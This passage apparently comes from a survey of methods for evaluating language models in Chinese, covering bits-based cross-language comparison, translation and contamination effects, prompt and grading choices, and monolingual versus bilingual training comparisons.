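One way to avoid the problems caused by dividing by length is to compare total bits. *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* (2018) argued for comparing the bits a model needs for a whole utterance with the bits needed for its translation, because bits per character depends on the writing system. In the worked example, the Chinese and English totals are both 160 bits.

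Two other measures use the same total. Bits per English character divides the total for either version by the number of characters in the English one, so both sentences score 160/130, or 1.23. Information parity, which Wen-Yi and colleagues used to compare Chinese and Western models, is the total for English divided by the total for the other language. Here it is 1, and a value of 0.8 would mean that the Chinese took 25 percent more bits than the English.

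*Apples to Apples?* tested whether these totals depend on text length. Across the ten languages, bits per byte had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the number of bytes, so languages with longer texts tended to look easier. Bits per character had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of characters. These correlations are partly expected, because a ratio tends to fall as its denominator grows. Total bits had no significant correlation with bytes (0.14), characters (−0.38) or tokens (−0.19), though ten languages are too few to rule out a moderate relation with characters. For BLOOM, only total bits ranked the four languages in the order of how much training data they had. For GPT-2, English was the easiest language by total bits but not by perplexity.

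Multilingual models also have to work out the language of a sentence from its first words. To keep this from affecting the score, Chang and colleagues gave each model the first half of a FLORES sentence and counted only the bits for the second half.

### Wording and information

Poelman and de Lhoneux object that a parallel text holds meaning constant, while a language model learns to predict wording. Some wordings of the same meaning are easier to predict than others. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a Spanish question about playing chess has a perplexity of 20. The English translations "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess" have perplexities of 22 and 18, so the choice of translation decides which language looks harder to predict.

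Poelman and de Lhoneux tested how often the choice of translation could change which language appeared easier to predict. They used about 2,000 English sentences with four German versions each, two of them translations and two paraphrased as much as possible. With models trained on one language each, the English sentence's average loss per token fell between the lowest and highest of its German versions in 47 percent of cases, so either language could appear easier. German was easier on average in each original set of translations. But when they put the German version with the lowest loss for each sentence in one set and the version with the highest loss in another, German appeared easier in the first set and English in the second.

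That is close to a worst case, since no translator always chooses the wording that takes the most bits. *Apples to Apples?* repeated the test without the paraphrases and added total bits. This time English took fewer bits than German in every set, including the one made from whichever of the two translations took fewer bits. Rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and became stable at around 500, so ordinary translation differences between English and German largely average out. Neither experiment included Chinese, where translators may have more freedom because Chinese is less like English than German is. The simplified and traditional versions of FLORES differ by 4 percent in bytes. A simplified character and its traditional equivalent take up the same space, so the wording must differ too.

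Averaging over more sentences does not remove the effect of a consistently wordy translation. Suppose another translator turns the Chinese sentence in the worked example into 44 characters that take 172 bits to encode. Total bits rise from 160 to 172, but bits per byte fall from 1.33 to 1.30 because the extra characters are easy to predict. In Poelman and de Lhoneux's comparison of six United Nations languages, French stood out as hard on the measures based on total bits because its translations were long.

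Languages also differ in what a sentence has to express. The Chinese 他买了书 can mean that he bought one book or several, but a translator into English has to choose. The English then includes information that the Chinese leaves open, and this information takes more bits to encode. A higher total for one language can therefore mean that its text contains more information or that the model is worse at predicting it, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

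### Translation direction, domain and contamination

The direction of translation matters because FLORES sentences were first written in English, so the Chinese side is always translated. Its Chinese may be more predictable than native writing where it follows familiar English patterns, or less predictable where it spells out foreign names in characters. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) found translated text as easy to predict as text originally written in the same language. That comparison used European Parliament speeches, some of which were translated into English, French or German and from there into a third language. For Chinese, a tester could add sentences first written in Chinese and translated into English. If the Chinese side were relatively harder to predict only in the sentences first written in English, the direction of translation would be the likely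 cause.

Parallel text keeps the subject the same across languages, but it doesn't ensure that the subject matches each model's training data. If a model was trained on plenty of English news but mostly novels in Chinese, a test on news would understate its Chinese. About 87 percent of the words used to train the small models in *Apples to Apples?* came from film and television subtitles. The models' rankings by total bits varied more between test collections than their rankings by the other measures. The paper considers this a strength because the totals respond to the text rather than the script. This variation also means that a result from FLORES may not hold for conversation or fiction.

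Contamination can affect one language more than the other. The English sentences in FLORES came from public websites, so a model's training data may include them, while the Chinese translations were new. If a model had memorized the English sentence in the worked example and needed only 80 bits for it, the Chinese sentence would look twice as hard to predict, even though the model's prediction of it had not changed.

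When training data is open, researchers can check whether it contains the test passages. Chang and colleagues found fewer than 10 of about 2,000 FLORES passages in their own training text for 98 percent of languages. Kim and Jung searched 89.5 million web documents for 201,686 FLORES sentences in many languages and found 53 whose first 50 characters matched. Outsiders cannot run such a search for a model whose training data is undisclosed. A safer test for such a model would use a few hundred sentences published after its training data was collected, some originally in Chinese and some in English, each newly translated into the other language.

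## Prompts, language of reasoning and grading

A model can get very different scores on the same Chinese questions depending on how the tester words the prompt, limits the length of the model's output and grades the answers. In an experiment from October 2026, a small Qwen model answered 11.4 percent of 588 Chinese questions correctly when it could write up to 1,024 tokens, and 58.8 percent when it could write up to 6,144. Most other choices change scores by only a few points, but that is enough to reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

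### Prompt language and worked examples

*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a Chinese test whose questions require linking several facts. One question asks when the Russian scientist who won the physics Nobel Prize in the year Putin was first elected president died. The model has to work out the year (2000), then the scientist (Alferov), then when he died (2019).

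The researchers gave 300 of these questions to two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5-pro) and two American ones (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o). They used Chinese prompts and their English translations, with and without a worked example, and asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Prompt | Chinese models | American models | Lead of the Chinese models |
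|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, Chinese, no example | 62.5 | 57.5 | 5.0 |
| Direct, Chinese, one example | 62.0 | 59.5 | 2.5 |
| Direct, English, no example | 64.5 | 60.0 | 4.5 |
| Direct, English, one example | 61.5 | 56.0 | 5.5 |
| Step by step, Chinese, no example | 65.5 | 60.5 | 5.0 |
| Step by step, Chinese, one example | 65.5 | 61.0 | 4.5 |
| Step by step, English, no example | 61.0 | 61.5 | −0.5 |
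| Step by step, English, one example | 63.5 | 60.5 | 3.0 |

Averaged over the other choices, Chinese prompts scored 1.3 points higher than English ones for the Chinese models and 0.1 points higher for the American models. The worked example lowered both averages by less than a point. With 300 questions, differences under about 5 points could be due to chance, so the experiment shows no reliable effect of prompt language. But a tester who used only one of the eight prompts could have found the Chinese models clearly ahead or tied with the American ones, depending on the prompt. Running every model on the same several prompts and averaging the results avoids this.

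Other experiments also found small effects, in different directions. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), translations from Spanish into Chinese averaged 8.33 for quality with English or Spanish prompts and 8.20 with Chinese prompts. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports slightly lower and more variable accuracy when the system prompt was in English than when it matched the question's language. In *Tears or Cheers?* (2026), however, Chinese prompts lowered accuracy on a test of emotional reactions in different cultures. The direction varied by task in *Drivel-ology* (2025), which covers texts that sound like nonsense but have a hidden meaning. English prompts worked better for multiple-choice questions and Mandarin prompts for classification.

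Translating the questions is riskier than translating the instructions. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally grounded tasks in 14 languages, accuracy fell by 8.08 points, to 36.40 percent, when the researchers translated the original prompts into English. A test of Chinese should therefore keep the questions in Chinese, even if the instructions are in English.

Worked examples help more on some tasks than others. For P-MMEval, Zhang and colleagues compared English instructions with and without examples in the language of the question, averaging over ten languages. For models with more than 50 billion parameters, examples added 9.4 points on the inference test XNLI and 7.7 points on choosing the best ending for a text, but only 1.4 points on knowledge questions and nothing on mathematics. Examples probably help most when they show how the test distinguishes its labels.

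### Reading the answer from the output

The program that extracts the answer can change a score even when the model's output stays the same. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used three programs to score the same saved set of Qwen3-8B answers to 1,319 English school mathematics problems. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37 percent, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.87 percent. A looser program that looked for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59 percent.

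Some of these errors depend on the language. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) scored eleven models on MGSM with a widely used extraction program and then with an improved one. The original program assumes English number formats, so it reads the French 2.000 ("two thousand") as 2. The new program raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0 to 90.0 percent but left every model's Chinese score unchanged, presumably because Chinese uses commas and decimal points as English does.

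Correcting faulty questions raised the Chinese scores by 4 to 8 points. GPT-5's score rose from 94.0 to 100.0 percent in Chinese and from 97.6 to 99.6 percent in English, which closed the gap. The corrected scores may overstate how good the models are in Chinese. The researchers retranslated questions that most strong models had failed, and if the models still failed, they retranslated them again or reworded the English original. This process would also have made questions easier if they were hard because of their Chinese rather than a mistake.

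Programs that extract answers can misread Chinese in ways specific to the language. Chinese counts in units of ten thousand, so a model may write 36,000 as 3.6万, and a program that takes the last number would read 3.6. Brackets also differ. *SCoRE* (2025), a test of long chains of reasoning, asks for the answer in 【】 in its Chinese prompt and in [] in its English prompt. Even so, the program could not extract some of the answers.

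In *Is GPT-OSS Good?*, gpt-oss-120b scored 20 percent on C-Eval. The paper's summary table lists 42 percent because it averages the researchers' own results with published ones. The evaluation normally limited replies to 2,000 tokens, but gpt-oss replies averaged about 200, so the limit probably cut off few of them. Exact-match scoring may have caused the low score. For MMMLU, by contrast, OpenAI removed formatting from each reply and searched for several translations of "Answer" in the prompt's language.

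Extraction failures are rare for most current models. In *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual reasoning test, the program that extracts answers failed on at most 0.35 percent of replies for every model except Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, where it failed on 3.56 percent. But glm-4.5 gave a readable answer to only about a third of the rewritten questions in the Translation Tax audit, so testers should report the share of unreadable replies for each model. They can also have a model find the answer when the program fails, as in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025).

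### Reasoning effort and output limits

Reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. On Chinese MMMLU, the much smaller gpt-oss-20b scores 78.0 percent at medium effort, about the same as gpt-oss-120b's 77.9 percent at low effort.

You and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models with their "thinking" mode on and off. Thinking added 7.8 to 8.8 points for three of them and 19.5 for the fourth, Qwen3-30B, which went from 27.7 to 47.3 percent. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 34.7 percent, above Qwen3-30B with thinking off but below it with thinking on. Thinking mainly helped the models combine facts. On three-step questions, it added 5.5 to 28.2 points when the models answered the whole question, but only 0.6 to 8.8 when they received the steps one at a time.

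Longer reasoning helps only if the model has room to finish. Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does the Linguistic Register of Thinking Matter?*, asked whether a model could reason in fewer tokens by writing in classical Chinese, which is terser than modern Chinese. They took 10,000 questions with answers and reasoning in modern Chinese and had a large Qwen model rewrite only the reasoning in classical Chinese. This cut the reasoning's average length from 1,458 characters to 421. They then trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on the result.

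Any gain could come from shorter reasoning alone, so a second copy of the model was trained on the same examples with the reasoning rewritten in concise modern Chinese. The table shows the percentage of 588 Chinese MMLU-ProX questions answered correctly under each of four output limits.

| Limit in tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4 | 32.3 | 50.9 | 58.8 |
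| Original model, told to be concise | 13.4 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 47.5 |
| Trained on concise modern Chinese | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 53.4 |
| Trained on classical Chinese | 52.9 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.6 |
| Related model without reasoning | 41.5 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 41.5 |

At the lowest token limit, the original model left 87.5 percent of the questions unanswered, usually because it ran out of tokens while still reasoning. The model trained on classical Chinese left 7.5 percent unanswered, and the one trained on concise modern Chinese left 3.1 percent. At the highest limit, the original model still left 14.3 percent unanswered but had the best score.

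Most of the benefit at low limits came from brevity, since concise modern Chinese did nearly as well as classical Chinese. Classical Chinese led by 0.7 to 2.4 points, which is too little to be significant on 588 questions, although it also led by 0.8 to 2.1 points on C-Eval and on a set of Chinese examination questions from AGIEval. Its replies were longer, averaging 394 tokens against 255 at the lowest limit, so its lead may come more from the extra reasoning than from the classical language.

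The token limit can also reverse a ranking. On C-Eval, the model trained on classical Chinese scored 73.5 percent against the original's 41.0 at 1,024 tokens, but 74.7 against 79.3 at 6,144. A test of how much Chinese a model knows should therefore set the limit high enough that almost no answers are missing. A low limit is reasonable if cost matters, but the score then partly measures brevity.

### The language in which a model reasons

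A model does not always reason in the language of the question. *HealMed* (2026) examined the replies of HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, a medical model, to 15 open-ended questions in each of three languages. All 15 replies to the Chinese questions included visible reasoning, mainly in Chinese. Nine replies to the Japanese questions included visible reasoning, which was mainly in Japanese in seven of them. The visible reasoning for the Thai questions often began in English. The sample is small, and Skorobogat and colleagues found that the models they tested nearly always reasoned in English.

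*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes two common ways to control the language a model reasons in. The tester can add an instruction such as "Please always think in Chinese", but models often reason in English anyway. The tester can also write the first few words of the reasoning in the desired language and let the model continue.

Requiring models to reason in a particular language can change the gap between their scores. In Takase and Honda's experiment with school mathematics in Chinese, Qwen2.5 led Llama 3.1 by 20.8 points when both reasoned in Chinese and by 10.4 points when both reasoned in English.

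According to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), models answering questions in various languages generally reason better in English, but they sometimes introduce errors when they translate the question. In earlier experiments summarized in *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), making models reason in the language of the question lowered accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks and raised it on culturally grounded ones. A mathematics test and a test of Chinese customs may therefore favor different reasoning languages.

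Testers should let each model reason in whatever language it normally uses if they want to compare what users will get. To compare how well models reason in Chinese, they should have every model reason in Chinese and check that it did, because otherwise a correct answer reached in English would count as evidence of reasoning in Chinese. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy separately from how consistently a model keeps to the requested language in its reasoning and in its answer.

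### Models as graders

Programs can check a letter or a number, but free-form answers are harder to grade. One method is to measure how much of the reference answer appears in the reply. Another, often called "LLM-as-a-judge", is to give the question, the reference answer and the reply to a language model, which decides whether the reply is correct.

You et al. graded answers both by their overlap with the correct answer and with model graders. On whole three-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 44.9 by overlap and 29.0 by model graders, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.0 and 72.8. DeepSeek-V3's lead was 27 points by overlap and 44 by model graders. Overlap can reward wrong answers that resemble the right one, such as a date with the wrong month.

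To check the model graders, the researchers compared their verdicts with people's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Doubao-1.5-pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o graded the answers, and the majority decided each verdict. Their kappa for agreement with people ranged from 0.953 to 0.977, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The graders were also among the models tested, so they sometimes graded their own answers, but the high agreement with people leaves little room for favoritism. Comparing a short fact with a reference answer is also an easy grading task.

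### The joint exercise of AI safety institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, published in January 2026, reports a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes. Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. A third model judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people judged the same replies.

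The grader disagreed with people on 10.6 percent of the Mandarin replies. The rate was higher in Japanese (18.9 percent) and Telugu (15.0), and lower in Farsi (8.9), French (8.3) and Korean (6.7). In the other four languages, including English and Cantonese, it was at most 5 percent. The institutes concluded that model graders are a useful baseline but still need human oversight.

The grader and the people agreed on 89.4 percent of the Mandarin replies, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. If each accepted 80 percent of the replies, which is close to the average across languages and models, they would agree on 68 percent by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.67, far below the values that You and colleagues report.

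Across languages, the grader and the human evaluators disagreed most often when a reply began with a warning but then did what it had warned against, and the grader accepted it. These errors all go in the model's favor, so a model that often adds such warnings would score too high. Some Mandarin disagreements were borderline. For example, when a reply revealed only the first letter of a name the model was supposed to keep secret, people marked it as a failure and the grader did not. People also applied the rules differently. The Chinese evaluator counted it as a failure when a model unintentionally repeated a password from the prompt, but the English evaluator did not.

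The low rate for Cantonese does not show that the grader was better at Cantonese than at Mandarin. The Cantonese test had only 148 prompts and left out the category that caused the most disagreement in the other languages. The models also rarely answered fully in Cantonese, so much of the "Cantonese" result comes from replies in other languages. One model replied entirely in English to 50 percent of the prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42 percent, while the other replied entirely in Mandarin to 43 percent.

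The guidelines required translators to leave personal names unchanged and to keep technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official translation. This could leave English names in a Mandarin prompt, and the institutes warn that such mixtures make a test less effective. They recommend adapting prompts to each language and culture, not just translating them literally. For Cantonese, machine translation often produced Mandarin or simplified characters, and a native speaker had to edit the output heavily.

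The institutes attribute more than 80 percent of the differences between the English verdicts and those in other languages to the content of the replies, and the rest to the evaluators' judgment. For example, a model might answer a question in Mandarin that it refused in English, or the reverse. Most of the results come from a single run, so some of these differences may be chance variation between replies. Repeating the same prompts in each language would reveal such variation.

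## Comparing monolingual and multilingual models

Researchers disagree about whether a model learns Chinese better from Chinese text alone or from Chinese and English together. The obvious test is to compare the scores of a Chinese-only model and a bilingual model on the same questions, with the same prompts and grading. But the models will also differ in size, training data or tokenizer.

### What two models can have in common

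Suppose a Chinese-only model learned from 10 billion tokens of Chinese. Its tokenizer also learned from Chinese alone, so its tokens are fairly long, 1.5 characters on average. A bilingual model reads Chinese and English in equal parts. Its tokenizer needs part of its vocabulary for English, so its Chinese tokens average only 1.25 characters. With these invented numbers, a researcher can match the two models on total training or on Chinese text:

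| | Chinese-only | Bilingual, equal total training | Bilingual, equal Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese tokens | 10 billion | 5 billion | 12 billion |
| English tokens | 0 | 5 billion | 12 billion |
| Total tokens | 10 billion | 10 billion | 24 billion |
| Chinese characters | 15 billion | 6.25 billion | 15 billion |

A bilingual model's training data includes both Chinese and English, so it can match a Chinese-only model in total training data or in the amount of Chinese, but not both.

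Giving both models the bilingual tokenizer removes the difference in tokenizers, but it leaves the Chinese-only model with thousands of English tokens that it never uses. That model's 10 billion tokens now cover 12.5 billion characters. If a model stores 2,048 numbers for each token in its vocabulary, 30,000 unused tokens account for about 61 million parameters, so two models with equal parameter counts may not have the same number of parameters available for Chinese.

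Text sources are also hard to match. Chinese and English web pages cover different subjects and vary in quality. Translating one set of documents into the other language makes the content equal, but then all the text in one language is translated.

Each way of matching the models answers a different question:

| What is equal | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Total training | With a fixed training budget, how much Chinese does a developer give up by spending part of it on English? |
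| Chinese text | Does English text, added to the same Chinese text, help or harm the model's Chinese? |
| Parameters | Which model is better at Chinese for roughly the same running cost? |
| Tokenizer | Does the difference remain when both models cut text in the same way? |
| Text sources | Does the difference remain when both models read the same kind of text? |

A bilingual model can score lower than a Chinese-only model with the same total amount of training simply because it was trained on half as much Chinese. That result would matter to a developer with a limited budget, but it would not show that English interferes with Chinese.

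### Four Chinese-only and four bilingual models

The study closest to this question is *Curse of bilinguality* (Zhou and Matusevych, 2025), which tested four existing Chinese-only models and four existing Chinese-English models on CLiMP and SLING, the two older tests built from pairs of similar sentences. Together the tests have 55 tasks. For each task, the researchers recorded how often a model gave the intended sentence in a pair the lower perplexity.

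The table ranks the models by their average score on 47 tasks. The average leaves out SLING's eight "baseline" tasks, in which both sentences are grammatical.

| Model | Languages | Parameters | Training text | Average score, 47 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Chinese | 0.11 billion | not given | 85 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | Chinese | 10 billion | 4 TB, including structured data | 82 |
| ChatGLM3 | Chinese, English | 6 billion | not given | 78 |
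| Baichuan | Chinese, English | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 77 |
| Qwen | Chinese, English | 14 billion | 3 trillion tokens | 76 |
| Yi | Chinese, English | 6 billion | 3.1 trillion tokens | 74 |
| CPM | Chinese | 2.6 billion | 100 GB | 67 |
| PanGu-α | Chinese | 2.6 billion | 100 GB | 60 |

Zhou and Matusevych looked for tasks on which every model in one group scored higher than every model in the other, rather than comparing averages. They found seven, and added nine on which the Chinese-only models would have won if PanGu-α had not scored so low. Of these 16 tasks, the Chinese-only models won 12 and the bilingual models won 4. The researchers concluded that English often harms a bilingual model's Chinese, an effect known as negative transfer. They considered this all the more notable because most of the Chinese-only models were smaller.

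### Does English training harm Chinese?

The conclusion depends on three premises: that the 16 tasks measure command of Chinese, that the Chinese-only models did better on them as a group, and that English text is the reason. The paper's tables raise problems for each.

As Zhou and Matusevych point out, scores on the eight baseline tasks show only which of two correct sentences a model prefers, so these tasks do not measure command of Chinese. Five of the Chinese-only models' 12 wins are on tasks that the paper lists as preference tasks. A sixth, "baseline men female", almost certainly belongs with them, because the paper counts eight such tasks and its results include exactly eight with "baseline" in the name, although the list spells one pair differently. Without these six tasks, the Chinese-only models lead by six tasks to four.

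That lead depends on making an exception for PanGu-α, which scored 0.0 percent on ten SLING tasks and 0.1 percent on two more. All 12 tasks test singular and plural pronouns, and Song and colleagues had already found that PanGu-α nearly always chose the singular. If PanGu-α counts like any other model, the Chinese-only group has only three wins, one of them on a preference task, and the bilingual models lead four to two on tasks with a right answer.

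One of the four bilingual wins, on the CLiMP task "with", has a margin of one sentence pair in a thousand. The lowest bilingual score is 84.8 percent and BERT's is 84.7. Some Chinese-only wins are also narrow, with a margin of 0.8 points on two tasks. The exception for PanGu-α was not simply a way to favor the Chinese-only models, because allowing any one model in a winning group to fall short would add two more Chinese-only wins and no bilingual ones. Either group can therefore come out ahead under a reasonable counting rule.

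Zhou and Matusevych also tested whether chance could explain the pattern. They drew random scores between 0 and 100 for two groups of four models on 55 tasks, 100,000 times, and found a pattern at least as strong as the real one in 0.069 percent of the runs. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it hardly matters that real scores are not spread evenly between 0 and 100. A much bigger problem is that the simulation treats every task as independent. BERT scored between 98.0 and 100.0 on all five of the winning preference tasks about number, so a single tendency of the model is counted as five results.

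The nine near-wins are also less surprising than they look. If the eight scores on each task were in random order, three models from one group would beat the whole other group while their fourth did not in 8 of the 70 possible arrangements, or on about 6 of 55 tasks. Chance would not make PanGu-α the exception every time, but its preference for singular pronouns accounts for seven of the nine cases. Even a tiny probability of getting these results by chance would show only that the two groups differ, not why.

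The groups differ in training method as well as in whether they learned English. BERT learned by filling in missing words, and ERNIE partly did, so these models can use the words on both sides of a gap. The researchers scored them with a substitute for perplexity, based on predicting each word from the rest of the sentence. CPM, PanGu-α and the bilingual models predict text from left to right. In the table of averages, BERT and ERNIE are at the top, the bilingual models are in the middle, and CPM and PanGu-α, which are Chinese-only, are at the bottom. This order matches the difference in training method at least as well as it matches the difference in languages.

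The amounts of data differ just as much. CPM and PanGu-α were each trained on 100 GB of Chinese, or roughly 36 billion characters. If only 5 percent of Qwen's 3 trillion tokens were Chinese, it would have been trained on 150 billion Chinese tokens. The bilingual models were therefore probably trained on more Chinese than these two, so English taking the place of Chinese text would not explain any lower scores. This is the best argument for the researchers' conclusion, because models with more parameters and more data still lost on some tasks. But Liu and colleagues found that skill in Chinese grammar begins to level off after a few billion tokens. After that, the tokenizer, the kind of text or the training method could easily decide a close comparison.

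The Chinese-only models' clearest win was on a CLiMP task about verbs that express the result of an action, where they all scored at least 90 percent and the bilingual models all scored less than 66. But on the matching task with adjectives, the bilingual models won, with at least 90.9 percent against at most 87.6. These opposite results on closely related constructions are hard to explain as a general harm from English. The Chinese-only models also won on a test of the question particle 吗, which is ungrammatical in a question that already contains "or". Yi scored 6.5 percent and Qwen 9.8. Part of this failure may come from the scoring, since a very predictable particle can improve a sentence's average.

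Zhou and Matusevych also measured how much a key word earlier in a sentence influenced the model's next prediction, comparing CPM with Yi on 100 sentences from each of two tasks. The key word had significantly more influence in CPM, which they took as a sign that CPM captures the relations between words better. But one of the tasks tested a preference between "her" and "him" after a female subject, so a stronger influence of the word "female" there only means a stronger preference for "her". Comparing only two models also cannot separate the effect of English from their other differences. The researchers acknowledge that the ideal experiment would use two models that differ only in their training languages.

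### Tokenizers and amounts of text

Earlier research had shown that other differences between models can easily look like an effect of language. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2021) compared multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages, with separate BERT models for nine languages, including Chinese. After further training on each task, the Chinese model scored higher than multilingual BERT by 0.4 points at finding names, 0.6 at identifying grammatical relations and 1.5 at judging sentiment, and the two were practically tied on question answering. The Finnish model's lead was larger, at 3.8 points on names and 5.7 on grammatical relations.

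The Chinese and multilingual models were trained on similar amounts of Chinese text, and their tokenizers split Chinese words into similar numbers of pieces. For Finnish, the multilingual model was trained on much less text and split words into more pieces. To separate the effects of text quantity and tokenizer, Rust and colleagues trained new models for Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, but not Chinese. For each language, they used the same Wikipedia text with either the language's own tokenizer or the multilingual one. The language's own tokenizer gave the better result in 38 of 48 comparisons. The researchers concluded that monolingual models' advantage comes from more text and a better-suited tokenizer, not from being monolingual. Although the models are old, they show that two Chinese models can differ because of their tokenizers even when trained on identical text.

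*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, the study in 250 languages, compared monolingual and multilingual models trained on equal amounts of text in the tested language. Adding other languages tended to help when the tested language had little text, especially if the languages were related and the model had enough capacity. It tended to hurt performance when the tested language had plenty of text. The study found this pattern across groups of languages, not for Chinese alone. If Chinese follows it, adding English should hurt performance, because Chinese has plenty of text and is not related to English.

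Chang and colleagues later built Goldfish, a more uniform set of 1,154 small monolingual models in 350 languages. They trained versions on 5 MB, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of text where that much was available, and adjusted these sizes for each language's byte premium. Simplified Chinese has its own models. According to the description of *zho_hans_5mb*, Chinese needs 0.94 times as many bytes as English, so the "5 MB" model was trained on 4.68 MB, or 1.09 million tokens, in ten passes.

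The Goldfish collection also includes a model trained on 1,000 MB of simplified Chinese text. At the same rate, that is about 220 million tokens before repetition, roughly a fifth of the billion that Liu and colleagues' models needed to learn most of the grammar in their test. Repeating the text during training makes up for part of the difference. The Goldfish models are a useful reference because the amount of Chinese they were trained on is known, which is rare.

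The Goldfish models do better for languages with little text than for Chinese. With at most 125 million parameters, they predicted sentences better than XGLM, a multilingual model with 4.5 billion parameters, in 60 of 102 languages. They did better than a 7.5-billion-parameter version of XGLM in only 2 of 30 languages. Those 30 have fairly plentiful text and include Chinese, so the Chinese Goldfish model very probably did worse than XGLM. According to the Chinese model's description, Goldfish models for such languages are not meant for comparison with modern large models.

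On MultiBLiMP, a grammar test in many languages, Goldfish models averaged 78.8 percent, against 78.0 for a Gemma 3 model eight times their size. This advantage does not apply to Chinese, because MultiBLiMP tests whether verbs agree with their subjects and Chinese verbs do not change form. On the Belebele reading questions, the Goldfish models averaged 28.2 percent, and the larger multilingual models in the comparison scored at most 29.0 percent. Lower perplexity therefore did not measurably improve reading or reasoning.

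### Equal English or equal total training

In 2026, several groups trained models that differed in language and little else. Of these studies, *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) most clearly separates equal exposure to one language from equal total training. Its 40 models share a tokenizer and have 310 million parameters each. The bilingual models each learned English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, with 1,500 training steps (about 50 million tokens) per language. English-only models had either 1,500 steps, to match the bilingual models' English training, or 3,000, to match their total.

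They tested whether learning another language changes how a model represents English concepts, such as whether it places "wedding dress" closer to "white" or to "red". They did not measure how well the models used Chinese. To compare two models, they aligned the models' internal representations using 3,000 common English words, then measured how differently the models placed 1,000 other concepts on 50 scales like white to red. In the table, zero is the average difference between English-only models that differ only in their random starting point.

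| What is equal | English-only model | Bilingual model | Median difference, same English documents | Median difference, separate English documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 1,500 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Total training | 3,000 steps | 1,500 English + 1,500 other | 0.53 | 0.32 |

The difference is two to three times as large when total training is equal, probably because the English-only model then gets twice as much English. The smaller difference, measured when both models get the same amount of English, is a better estimate of the added language's effect, though some of it may come from the bilingual model's doubled training steps. Chinese was one of the added languages, so the study shows that Chinese can affect a model's English concepts. It does not show how English affects a model's Chinese, which would require Chinese-only models trained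 for 1,500 and 3,000 steps and a test of Chinese.

### Matched models tested in Chinese

*Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (Zeng, Feng and Frank, 2026) comes closer to such a test. The researchers had commercial language models write 100 million words of English conversation between parents and children, then translate it into Spanish, Chinese and Dutch. Using the same conversations in each language avoided unequal text sources, but the models learned Chinese translated from English. The researchers then trained small models with about 124 million parameters, three for each condition.

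| Training text | Chinese perplexity |
|---|---|
| 100 million words of Chinese | 5.3 |
| 50 million Chinese, 50 million English, mixed at random by conversation | 6.0 |
| 50 million Chinese, 50 million English, one language per parent | 7.3 |
| Chinese and English mixed within conversations, by sentence | 23.9 |
| Chinese and English mixed within sentences | 16.6 |

The bilingual model that read the two languages in separate conversations was trained on half as much Chinese as the Chinese-only model, and its perplexity was about 13 percent higher. On tests of word meaning and grammar, including the ZhoBLiMP grammar test, the bilingual models came close to the Chinese-only one. The perplexities are only roughly comparable because each condition had its own tokenizer. Rerunning the Spanish version of the experiment with one shared tokenizer gave nearly the same results, but the researchers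 did not repeat this check in Chinese.

This comparison holds the total amount of training constant. It shows that replacing half the Chinese with English reduces performance only slightly at this scale. Testing whether the English itself helps or harms would require a Chinese-only model trained on 50 million words, which the study does not include. It does include an English-only model of that kind, and adding 50 million words of another language made little or no difference to results on English grammar and word meaning. Replacing the Spanish with the same words in random order made no difference either, and even random characters did little damage when the tokenizer was held constant. A model of this size apparently has enough capacity for 50 million words of English whatever else it is trained on, so the experiment may be too small to show competition between languages.

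A model can score above zero on a Chinese test without having learned any Chinese. Similarity scores from models trained only on English still correlated positively with human judgments of how similar Chinese words are in meaning. Related Chinese words often share a character, so their tokens overlap even for a model that has never seen them.

*Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026), a tokenizer study, matches the amount of Chinese text instead. The researchers trained 39 models, each with about 1.1 billion parameters, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used four kinds of tokenizer, trained on 419, 20, five and two languages. All have a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, so each language gets a larger share when the tokenizer covers fewer languages.

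They measured transfer from English to Chinese by comparing a Chinese-only model with a bilingual model after both had read the same number of Chinese tokens:

transfer = (loss of the Chinese-only model − loss of the bilingual model) / loss of the Chinese-only model.

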